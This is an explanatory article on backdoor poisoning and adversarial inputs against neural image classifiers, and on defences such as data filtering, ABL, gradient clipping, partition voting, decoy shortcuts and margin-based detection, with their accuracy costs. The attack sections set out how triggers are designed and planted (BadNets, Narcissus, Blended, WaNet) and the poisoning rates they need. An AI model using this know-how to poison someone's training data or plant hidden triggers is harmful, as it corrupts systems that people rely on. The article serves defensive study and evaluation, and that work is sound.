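# Defending neural network classifiers against backdoors and adversarial inputs, and what it costs in accuracy

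## How classifiers are attacked, and how a defence is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "bird". Most are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An attacker who can tamper with those examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier give a chosen label to any image carrying a chosen mark. If attackers can alter only the images given to the trained classifier, they can still change its label, often with alterations too small for a person to notice. Many defences against these attacks make the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Judging whether a defence is worth that loss requires exact definitions of the attack and the score.

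### From pixels to a label

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and passes through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning of image classifiers, write the work of one layer as

activations = φ(weights × previous activations + biases)

For the first layer, the "previous activations" are the image. Training sets the weights and biases, and φ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. Each unit that performs this sum is a neuron, and its output is its activation. In convolutional networks, which are common in vision, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of the image.

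The usual choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3, inputs of 1 and 2 give a sum of −3, so the activation is 0. Inputs of 4 and 1 give an activation of 4, and inputs of 400 and 1 give 796. ReLU sets no upper limit on the activation. Any particular network has a limit because pixel values have a maximum, but it can be far above anything an ordinary image produces.

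The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. If the logits are 6.0 for bird, 3.5 for aeroplane and 1.0 for frog, the label is "bird". The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 2.5 for bird and −2.5 for aeroplane. Backdoored models tend to show unusually large margins for the attacker's class, and some repairs start from this observation.

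ReLU has no upper bound, so an attacker can strengthen a backdoor by amplifying the activations it depends on, as an experiment by Gu and colleagues illustrates. In a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the attacker's mark was present. The backdoor survived when they retrained the later layers on clean images of Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on marked ones. When they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy on marked images fell to 45.1%, and with a factor of 100 it fell to 30.8%. The stronger attack also reduced accuracy on clean images, to 68.3% with a factor of 20 and 59.4% with a factor of 100. Activation clipping, which replaces any activation above a set bound with the bound itself, is a defence against such amplification.

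### Planting a backdoor

In the basic *BadNets* attack, the attacker copies some training images, stamps a small pattern (the trigger) on each copy, changes the labels to the ones they want, and adds the copies to the training set. A model trained on this set in the ordinary way learns to give triggered images the attacker's labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark, and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. At most 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. A buyer who tested such a model on held-out clean images would have no reason to reject it.

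The poisoning rate is the number of altered training examples divided by the size of the training set. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that experiments most often used rates of 1% and 5%. Some attacks need far less. The choice of denominator also matters, because an attack that poisons only one class can have a tiny rate over the whole set and a much larger one within that class.

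*BadNets* is a dirty-label attack. The poisoned picture still looks like a stop sign but is labelled "speed limit", so a person looking through the data could spot the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label because the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This makes the trigger harder to implant, because the network can learn to recognise a bird from the rest of the picture without relying much on the trigger. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With 25 poisoned images, the dirty-label version of the *BadNets* attack made the network assign 88.12% of triggered test images to the target class, compared with 2.60% for the clean-label version.

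Their own attack, Narcissus, gets around the problem by designing the trigger. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public pictures, tunes it briefly on examples of the target class, and then searches for one faint pattern that makes the stand-in more confident of that class whenever the pattern is added. The trigger in effect acts as a concentrated feature of the class. With this trigger, the same 25 images (0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class) gave a 97.36% success rate. Clean accuracy was 95.20%, against 95.59% for a model trained without poison. However, the attacker made the pattern three times stronger at test time, reasoning that test images get less scrutiny than training data.

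Triggers also differ in whether they change from image to image. A fixed trigger, like the *BadNets* patch, is the same in every image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the Blended attack, which also uses a fixed trigger but spreads it across the whole image. The attack blends a faint second picture k into the image x by computing αk + (1 − α)x. A small α hides the pattern in the training data, and a larger α at test time makes the attack more reliable. In the paper's face-recognition tests, 115 poisoned images could be enough for a success rate above 80%.

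An input-dependent trigger changes with the picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator to make a separate trigger for every image, and trained the classifier so that a trigger made for one image fails on another. A defender who recovers one trigger therefore learns little about the others. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which warps each picture very slightly, is a borderline case because the warp is the same for all images but the pixel changes it causes depend on the picture's content. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, accordingly classes WaNet as specific to each sample.

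These attacks also require different levels of access. For Blended and Narcissus, the attacker only has to contribute training data. For WaNet, the attacker has to control the training itself, because it includes a step in which randomly warped images keep their true labels, so that the network responds only to the chosen warp. Filtering a dataset therefore does not protect a customer who downloads a model already trained with WaNet.

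### Altering the input at test time

The second attack changes the classifier's input rather than its training. Given a correctly labelled image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier misclassify x + δ. The change must stay within a perturbation budget, a maximum size ε in a stated norm (a way of measuring size). Two norms are the most common.

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to change by up to 8 of the original steps, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Every value in the image may change by this much at the same time.

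The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 budget limits the total change, so the attacker must choose how to distribute it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could shift one value by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Moving every value by 8 steps would give an l2 size of about 1.74, well over that budget, so figures for the two norms are not interchangeable.

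*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, sets the budget at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers choose budgets small enough to keep the true label the same. Croce and colleagues call resistance to these small changes necessary but not sufficient. The warp in WaNet shows why, because a person barely notices it even though it can change many pixel values by more than the budget.

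An attacker who knows the weights can find δ by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each input value by a small step in the direction that most raises the classifier's error, then trims the result back to the budget. An attacker without the weights can query the model, or compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the particular defence in place.

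### Scoring a defence on 1,000 images

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and an attacker has planted a backdoor whose target is "bird". All the counts that follow are invented.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. The backdoored classifier labels 940 of 1,000 correctly, or 94.0%. After a repair it labels 925 correctly, or 92.5%, a loss of 1.5 percentage points relative to the backdoored model. A twin model trained by the same recipe but without effective poison might score 94.5%, and relative to the twin the loss is 2.0 points. Both figures are correct, so a reported loss should be given with its reference model. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the change as accuracy after minus accuracy before, so these losses are negative in their notation.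 Published figures have other problems too. For example, many papers omit clean accuracy altogether.

For the backdoor scores, the tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that are not birds and counts where they go.

| Label given to the 900 triggered images | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (the attacker's class) | 873 | 45 |
| The true class | 18 | 765 |
| Some other wrong class | 9 | 90 |

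The attack success rate is the first row divided by 900, and it falls from 97.0% to 5.0% after the repair. Recovered accuracy is the second row divided by 900, and it rises from 2.0% to 85.0%. The two rates add up to at most 100%, and the third row makes up the difference. After the repair, that row contains 90 images that the classifier still gets wrong, but doesn't assign to the attacker's target class. If the repaired model labels 831 of the same 900 images correctly without the trigger (92.3%), the trigger still lowers its accuracy by about seven percentage points. Wu and colleagues found that the third row's share of images was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

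Leaving out the real birds matters because a perfect classifier would label all 100 triggered birds "bird", and a tester who included them would record a 10% attack success rate where no attack exists. Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over the whole test set, including images that truly belong to the attacker's class. Even with those images excluded, a defence should not be expected to reach zero, because ordinary errors also put some images in that class. Zeng and colleagues' unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model put 0.44% of triggered images there.

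Papers use different names for recovered accuracy, and the differences can mislead. Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy, a term that usually refers to adversarial inputs. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls it "poisoned accuracy". *RAB* (2020), which presents a training method with provable guarantees against backdoors, calls the corresponding score "empirical robust accuracy" and computes it only on the triggered images that fooled the undefended model. In the invented example, the score would cover 873 images instead of 900, and the undefended model would score 0% by definition.

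Attack success and clean accuracy are more informative as separate scores than combined into one. The defence effectiveness rate in *BackdoorBench* takes the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, adds one and halves the result. The repair above scores (0.92 − 0.015 + 1) / 2, or about 0.95. A repair that reduced attack success by the same amount but lowered clean accuracy by 30 points would still score 0.81, and a defence that did nothing would score 0.5.

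Robust accuracy usually means the share of all test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a named attack and budget. For example, another classifier, trained to resist adversarial inputs, labels 850 of the 1,000 unaltered images correctly. An attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 makes it mislabel 350 of those. Its robust accuracy is 500 out of 1,000, or 50.0%, because the 150 images it mislabelled from the start also count as failures. Its clean accuracy is 85.0%, 9.5 points lower than the never-poisoned twin's.

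The 50.0% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might break 40 more images and lower the bound to 46.0%. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is intractable in general, so testers use attacks to bound it from above and proofs to bound it from below. Certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful change within the budget. If a proof covers 300 of the images, certified accuracy is 30.0%, and true robust accuracy lies between 30.0% and 46.0% after the better attack. Some proofs rely on a Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin exceeds the largest reduction that a change within the budget could cause, the label cannot change.

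### What the defender can reach

According to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to plant the backdoor during training and later present the trigger, so a defender can intervene at either stage or repair the model in between. The defender's options depend on what they have access to. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from a finished model, and about a third act during training.

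The most common extra requirement is a small clean dataset, which most of the 32 defences in *BackdoorBench* need. The fine-tuning defences in that benchmark use 5% of the training data, or 2,500 trusted images for CIFAR-10. A few defences need no clean data, including a pruning method that uses only the network's weights. The table combines the groupings of defences used by NIST and by Wu and colleagues, and adds activation clipping.

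| What the defender controls | Kinds of defence it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Finding and removing suspect examples; checking where examples came from | No help if someone tampers with the weights directly |
| Training process | Isolating suspect examples or limiting their influence; voting among models trained on separate parts of the data; adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels | Unavailable for a model that arrives already trained |
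| Finished weights | Reconstructing the trigger; pruning suspect neurons; clipping activations; proving bounds on the output | Many methods also need clean data |
| Inputs at test time | Rejecting or cleaning suspect images; taking the commonest label over many noisy copies of an image | Any backdoor stays in the model |
| A small clean dataset | Fine-tuning or unlearning; choosing pruning thresholds and clipping bounds; measuring clean accuracy | Repairs also need access to the weights |

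## Training on data that may be poisoned

A defender who controls training can look for poisoned examples and remove them, limit how far any one example moves the weights, or train many models on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote. Removal reduces accuracy only slightly when it works, but it can miss triggers the filter was not designed to detect. Voting is provably robust to a limited number of poisoned examples, but so far that number is only a few images on datasets harder than handwritten digits.

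### Removing suspect examples

Poisoned images can be easier to find in a network's activations than in the pictures themselves. A network trained on poisoned data learns to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label. Among the images labelled "bird", the activations of real birds then form one cloud, and those of mislabelled aeroplanes with a trigger form another. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter with five steps:

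1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the activations of a late layer for every image with that label, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction v in which these activations vary most, using singular value decomposition.
4. Give each image the score ((activations − class average) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

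The third step works because the poisoned images form a separate cloud, which stretches the class in one direction. If a fraction p of the class is poisoned and the centres of the two clouds are a distance d apart, the gap adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose a class has 5,000 real bird images and 500 poisoned ones, each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction, and d is 10. The gap adds about 8.3 to the variance along that line, so v points along it. Real bird images score about 2 on average, and poisoned images about 84.

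Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if d² is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, this guarantee requires d to be at least 8.1. With only 250 poisoned images, d must be at least 11.2, so poisoned images are harder to find when there are fewer of them.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 in 16 runs, with 250 or 500 poisoned images and small triggers, some of them a single pixel. Attack success was between 74.2% and 99.9% before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it was at most 2.0% in 14 of the runs. It was just over 8% in the other two, but a network trained without any poisoned images also put 8.0% of those triggered images in the target class. In the worst run, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images. That was too few to implant the trigger used in that run, but the Narcissus attack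 needs only 25 poisoned images.

The filter also removes clean images. With a limit of 500 poisoned images, the published procedure removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed are clean. CIFAR-10 has enough images that accuracy changes little. After retraining, clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 93.0% in the reported runs, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. In a dataset with rare classes, the same quota could remove most of a class.

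A larger problem is that some triggers do not produce a separate cloud. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues used the filter to pick out the most suspicious 1% of the training images. It did well against *BadNets* but poorly against four attacks with more complex triggers, including Blended and the input-dependent attack of Nguyen and Tran. Li and colleagues suggest that triggers covering the whole image leave confusing activations. Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that data filters in general work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that change from image to image. The original filter's score is still used, for example in the backdoor defence *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

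Li and colleagues proposed a method called ABL, which measures how quickly the network learns each image. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gives to the image's label, so an image the network has learned well has a loss near zero. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data).

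ABL widens this difference before acting on it. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ of each image with

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

While ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once ℓ falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises it. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, so the network's confidence on clean images tends to stay near that level, but it learns the poisoned images so fast that their loss falls below 0.5. ABL then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises the loss on all the other images minus the loss on the isolated ones, which trains the network to stop giving the isolated images their labels. Thousands of poisoned images may still be in the main set, but they all link the same trigger to the same class, so unlearning that link on a few hundred examples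 can be enough.

With 10% of the training data poisoned, ABL reduced average attack success over ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. Success fell to 3.04% for *BadNets* but only to 16.23% for Blended. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, 1.2 points higher than for the backdoored models and 4.4 points lower than for a matching model trained on clean data. ABL still worked fairly well with half the data poisoned, reducing attack success to 4.98% for *BadNets* and 27.28% for Blended. At 70% poisoning, it failed against Blended, which had a success rate of 62.28%.

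Mistaking a clean image for a poisoned one does more harm in ABL than in a filter. A filter only loses the example, whereas ABL trains the network away from the image's correct label. Isolating more images therefore lowered both attack success and clean accuracy, and Li and colleagues recommend isolating less than 5% of the data. If the dataset contains no poison, every isolated image is clean. Discarding the isolated images and retraining does less harm but can leave more of the backdoor. In a test with *BadNets*, Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the data, at least half of it clean, and retrained from scratch on the rest. Clean accuracy was 86.02% and attack success was 11.21%.

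### Limiting each example's pull on the weights

Another approach keeps every example but limits how much each one can affect the weights, so the defender doesn't have to decide which ones are poisoned. For each example in a small batch, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Nothing limits the length of a gradient, so a single example can dominate the step.

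Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) changes this in two ways. It first clips the gradient g of each example to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖₂)

A gradient shorter than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C. The algorithm then adds noise before taking the step:

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

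Here η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The noise for each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC. Gradient clipping acts on the updates made during training, not on activations.

Suppose a batch of 100 contains 99 clean gradients of length 1 and one poisoned gradient of length 50. Without clipping, the poisoned example can move the weights by up to 0.5η in one step. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, it can move them by at most 0.01η, the same as any other example.

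Poisoned gradients tend to be long. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They stamped a white square on 1% of the images, labelled those images "coat", and retrained a network on the altered data. In the early epochs, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones and pointed in different directions. These differences shrank as the network learned the trigger. Clipping removes the poisoned gradients' advantage in length, and noise can hide some of their remaining influence. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the intuition that noise can drown out the influence of poisoned examples more easily than that of clean ones because poisoned examples are a small part of the data.

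Most of the protection appears to come from clipping gradients. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that many poisoning attacks become much weaker under clipping, even without noise. Attackers usually try to make each poisoned example produce a large error, because doubling the gradient halves the number of examples they need. Clipping removes this advantage by limiting the size of each gradient, but it doesn't change the direction, so many poisoned examples that pull the same way still add up. The paper therefore describes a stronger attack whose gradients are large and also distinguishable by their direction.

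*HaS-Nets* (2020) measured attack success under DP-SGD on Fashion-MNIST, with a clipping threshold of C = 4 and very little noise. In a simple fully connected network, ordinary backdoor attacks succeeded only 10–20% of the time, but an attack adapted to produce smaller gradients, which pass through clipping unchanged, reached 63%. In a convolutional network, however, the ordinary attack was more effective than the adapted one.

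Hong and colleagues mostly studied attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. When they added randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, a simple model lost 2.8% of its accuracy with ordinary training and 1.1% with clipping at C = 4. Adding noise slightly weakened the protection. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack of the same kind, and at C = 2 the loss grew from 17.8% to 21.7%.

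The main objection to DP-SGD is that it reduces accuracy. *HaS-Nets* calls the drop in clean accuracy significant, and Hong and colleagues had to rule out noise levels that lost more than 10% of the clipped model's accuracy. The spectral filter reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than half a percentage point. DP-SGD is therefore hard to recommend on its measured results alone, but its noise also makes it possible to prove a limit on the effect of poisoned data.

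### Voting among separately trained models

A simpler way to get a proof is to let each training example affect only one model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. At test time, all k classifiers vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If classes tie, the one that comes first in the list of classes wins.

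Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. This limit holds only if training is repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Otherwise, retraining could change the votes of models whose parts the attacker never touched.

The number of poisoned examples that a vote can tolerate follows directly. Suppose class a wins with n_a votes and class b has n_b. The most harmful thing one poisoned example can do is move a vote from a to b, which narrows the gap by two. After r such examples, a has n_a − r votes and b has n_b + r. Class a still wins if

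n_a − r > n_b + r

or if the two sides are equal and a has the lower index. The largest safe r is therefore (n_a − n_b) / 2, rounded down, if a has the lower index. If b has the lower index, it is (n_a − n_b − 1) / 2, rounded down. With more than two classes, the defender repeats the calculation for every rival and takes the smallest answer.

Suppose 150 of 250 models vote "bird", 60 vote "aeroplane" and the other 40 vote for other classes. In the worst case, 44 poisoned examples switch 44 votes from "bird" to "aeroplane", and "bird" still wins by 106 to 104. A 45th ties the vote at 105 each, and ties go to the class with the lower index, so the label is safe against 45 examples if "bird" has the lower index and 44 if "aeroplane" does. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered copy may land in a different part, so the label is safe against only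 22 altered images in either case.

The calculation also applies to votes from a training set that is already poisoned. If the gap is wide enough, a clean training set that differs from it by at most r examples would have given the same label.

For a backdoor, the defender counts the votes on the triggered image. The proof then guarantees that poison did not change that image's label, but not that the label is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this defense assumes the trigger would not fool the classifier if none of the training data were poisoned.

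Levine and Feizi's published results are much weaker than those of the invented vote above. In the table, "examples tolerated" is the number of training examples inserted or deleted at which certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
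| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

More models allow a wider gap in votes but leave each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, 50 models get about 1,000 images each and 250 models get about 200, too few to learn the task well. Even the 50-model vote is about 22 points less accurate than the ordinary network that Tran and colleagues trained. It guarantees its predictions on half of the test images against nine poisoned examples, but Narcissus needs more than nine to succeed.

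The loss of accuracy comes mostly from learning visual features on so little data. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn its features from all the images and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.02%, and half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not cover *BadNets* or Narcissus, because both alter images.

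*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then probably depend on models that need less data rather than on better voting schemes.

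### Provable limits since 2025

The vote calculation is pessimistic because it treats any model that receives a poisoned example as lost. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead analyses each model to find how many changed labels it can withstand. For sufficiently wide networks, it computes this number exactly in polynomial time. When the individual models were robust, a vote among a few gave stronger guarantees than a vote among very many, and training took much less compute. The method covers only changed labels, and extending it to networks of ordinary width remains an open problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also seeks exact answers, using a general optimisation technique.

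*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives one guarantee covering changes to both the training data and the test image. It treats training and testing as random processes and bounds how much an attacker can change the probability of each label. Partition voting can be treated as picking one of the N models at random. If the attacker inserts or deletes R examples, the chance of picking an affected model is at most R/N, so no label's probability can change by more than that. The winner is safe if its share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2R/N. If 150 of 250 models vote for the winner and 60 for the runner-up, the shares differ by 0.36, so R can be at most 44. This matches the direct count when ties go against the winner.

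Adding random noise to the test image then limits the effect of small changes to that image too, and the paper gives a formula for combining the two limits. The paper also covers DP-SGD, where the attacker's influence depends on the noise, the number of training steps and the chance that each example enters a batch. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

With DP-SGD, the defender has to train many models to estimate the probabilities these guarantees depend on, and the added randomness can lower clean accuracy. The guarantees also cover only small changes to the test image. One set of MNIST experiments allows an l2 change of up to 0.2, but turning a single black pixel white, as in the simplest *BadNets* attack, is a change of 1.

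### Trapping the backdoor in a decoy

Filters and ABL have to work against thousands of poisoned images, far more than any of these proofs allow on CIFAR-10. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compares ten such defences with a new one that also relies on how quickly networks learn triggers. The new method adds a small branch, the decoy shortcut, which runs from the image straight to the final classifier alongside the main network. The two train together, and the defender discards the shortcut at the end. The method needs no clean data, and in a timing test it took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training.

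Early in training, the shortcut learned triggers faster than the main network did, but it learned ordinary images less well. The main network eventually learns the backdoor too if nothing prevents it, so Zhu and colleagues add loss terms that push the activations and predictions of the two branches apart and keep the shortcut learning in the direction it has already taken. Removing any one of these terms let the WaNet attack succeed more than 80% of the time.

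The shortcut also learns some easy clean images, which the main network needs to learn as well. During training, the combined prediction therefore gives the main network the weight

H_main / (H_main + H_shortcut)

where H is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. When the shortcut is confident about an image, most of the weight goes to the main network, which then has a chance to learn it. Fixed equal weights also stopped *BadNets*, but clean accuracy was only 82.22%, compared with almost 90% for the entropy rule.

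The table gives results for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each pair shows attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent. The last four attacks are clean-label. SIG adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class. CL first makes those images harder to recognise so that the network relies on the trigger. PCBA, from 2025, also chooses which images to poison.

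| Attack | No defence | ABL | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100.00 / 94.36 | 0.70 / 90.47 | 0.00 / 94.11 |
| Blended | 99.76 / 94.57 | 7.04 / 90.17 | 0.00 / 94.07 |
| WaNet | 95.84 / 94.21 | 19.93 / 80.78 | 1.86 / 92.82 |
| Input-aware dynamic | 95.18 / 94.66 | 94.21 / 83.07 | 0.76 / 93.41 |
| SIG | 64.79 / 95.09 | 5.61 / 92.34 | 0.00 / 94.70 |
| CL | 94.73 / 95.03 | 2.68 / 86.50 | 0.74 / 94.62 |
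| Narcissus | 99.36 / 94.21 | 41.73 / 72.53 | 0.27 / 93.52 |
| PCBA | 99.90 / 93.49 | 62.45 / 70.34 | 0.00 / 91.78 |

Across the study's ten attacks, the decoy reduced average attack success from 94.54% to 0.44%, and average clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower than in the backdoored models. The decoy worked as well against the four clean-label attacks as against the others, whereas ABL failed against two of the four. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, with a smaller network, the decoy lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and ABL by about 21. The loss was larger than average in the attacker's target class, "aeroplane". A model trained on poisoned data with the decoy labelled 84.4% of aeroplanes correctly, compared with 90.8% for a model trained on clean data.

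The size of the shortcut strongly affects how well the defense works against complex triggers. On the smaller network, WaNet's attack success was 1.33% with the recommended two blocks of layers, 81.71% with one block, and 80.41% with three. BadNets stayed at zero in every case, so a defender who tested the design only against a simple patch would not notice the problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend one block for each point at which the main network halves the image's resolution, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on that rule.

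Zhu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, and the most successful had a success rate of only 1.90%. The attackers tuned their triggers on a substitute model, and the researchers attribute the low rates to the triggers transferring poorly to a freshly trained network. An attacker whose triggers transfer better could do more damage.

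## Repairing a trained model by clipping its activations

Someone who receives a finished classifier has the network and, usually, a few trusted images, so they cannot filter its training data or add a decoy shortcut. A group at Pennsylvania State University has developed a repair that only puts an upper bound on each activation and leaves the weights unchanged. As a side effect, a backdoor lets the attacker's class reach a much larger margin than the other classes. The repair relies on this difference, which also lets a defender test for a backdoor without any images.

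### Why the attacker's class reaches unusually large margins

A backdoor trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label, whereas ordinary photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and lighting. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, argue that this repetition makes the network overfit to the trigger. Neurons that raise the target class's logit produce abnormally large activations, and the logits of the other classes fall. They illustrated the second effect with a CIFAR-10 classifier that had a one-pixel backdoor targeting the class "deer". When they searched for an input that maximised the deer logit, the other logits were much lower than in a clean classifier, although the search did nothing to lower them.

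A trigger also has to outweigh everything else in the picture, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let D(x) be the target logit minus the logit of the image's true class, so D is negative when the true class is ahead. Suppose training has fitted both a clean image x and its poisoned copy x + δ, each with a lead of more than τ for its training label:

D(x) < −τ and D(x + δ) > τ

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, combine these with a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as a straight line near x:

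D(x + δ) ≈ D(x) + δ · ∇D(x)

Here ∇D(x) is the gradient, the rate at which D changes with each input value. D has to rise from below −τ to above τ, so

δ · ∇D(x) > 2τ

For example, if the network separates its training images by at least 3, the trigger has to change the difference between the two logits by at least 6.

The argument assumes that the attacker adds a small pattern to the image, that the network is nearly linear over that distance, and that training has fitted the clean and poisoned images with the same minimum lead, τ. A bright patch that replaces pixels is not a small change. For a purely linear classifier the result is exact. The trigger pattern alone gives the target class a lead of at least 2τ over each class it was trained to override, while ordinary images are only guaranteed a lead of τ. Both are lower bounds, so the argument does not prove that the target class has the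 largest margin, and a class with very distinctive features could have a larger one.

In a toy problem with three classes of 500 points each, Wang and colleagues found that ten poisoned points gave the target class an abnormally large maximum margin, and 100 made the effect more obvious. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the raised target logit as a backdoor's primary effect, although its repair changes the weights.

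### Detecting a backdoor from the margins

MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection, looks for a class whose largest possible margin is out of line with the others:

1. For a class c, start from an image of random pixel values and alter it by gradient ascent to increase the margin of c, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. Repeat from 30 random starts and keep the largest margin found.
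3. Do this for all K classes. Set aside the largest of the K margins, r_max, and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the rest.
4. Calculate p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1), where H(r) is the probability under the fitted curve that a margin is no larger than r.
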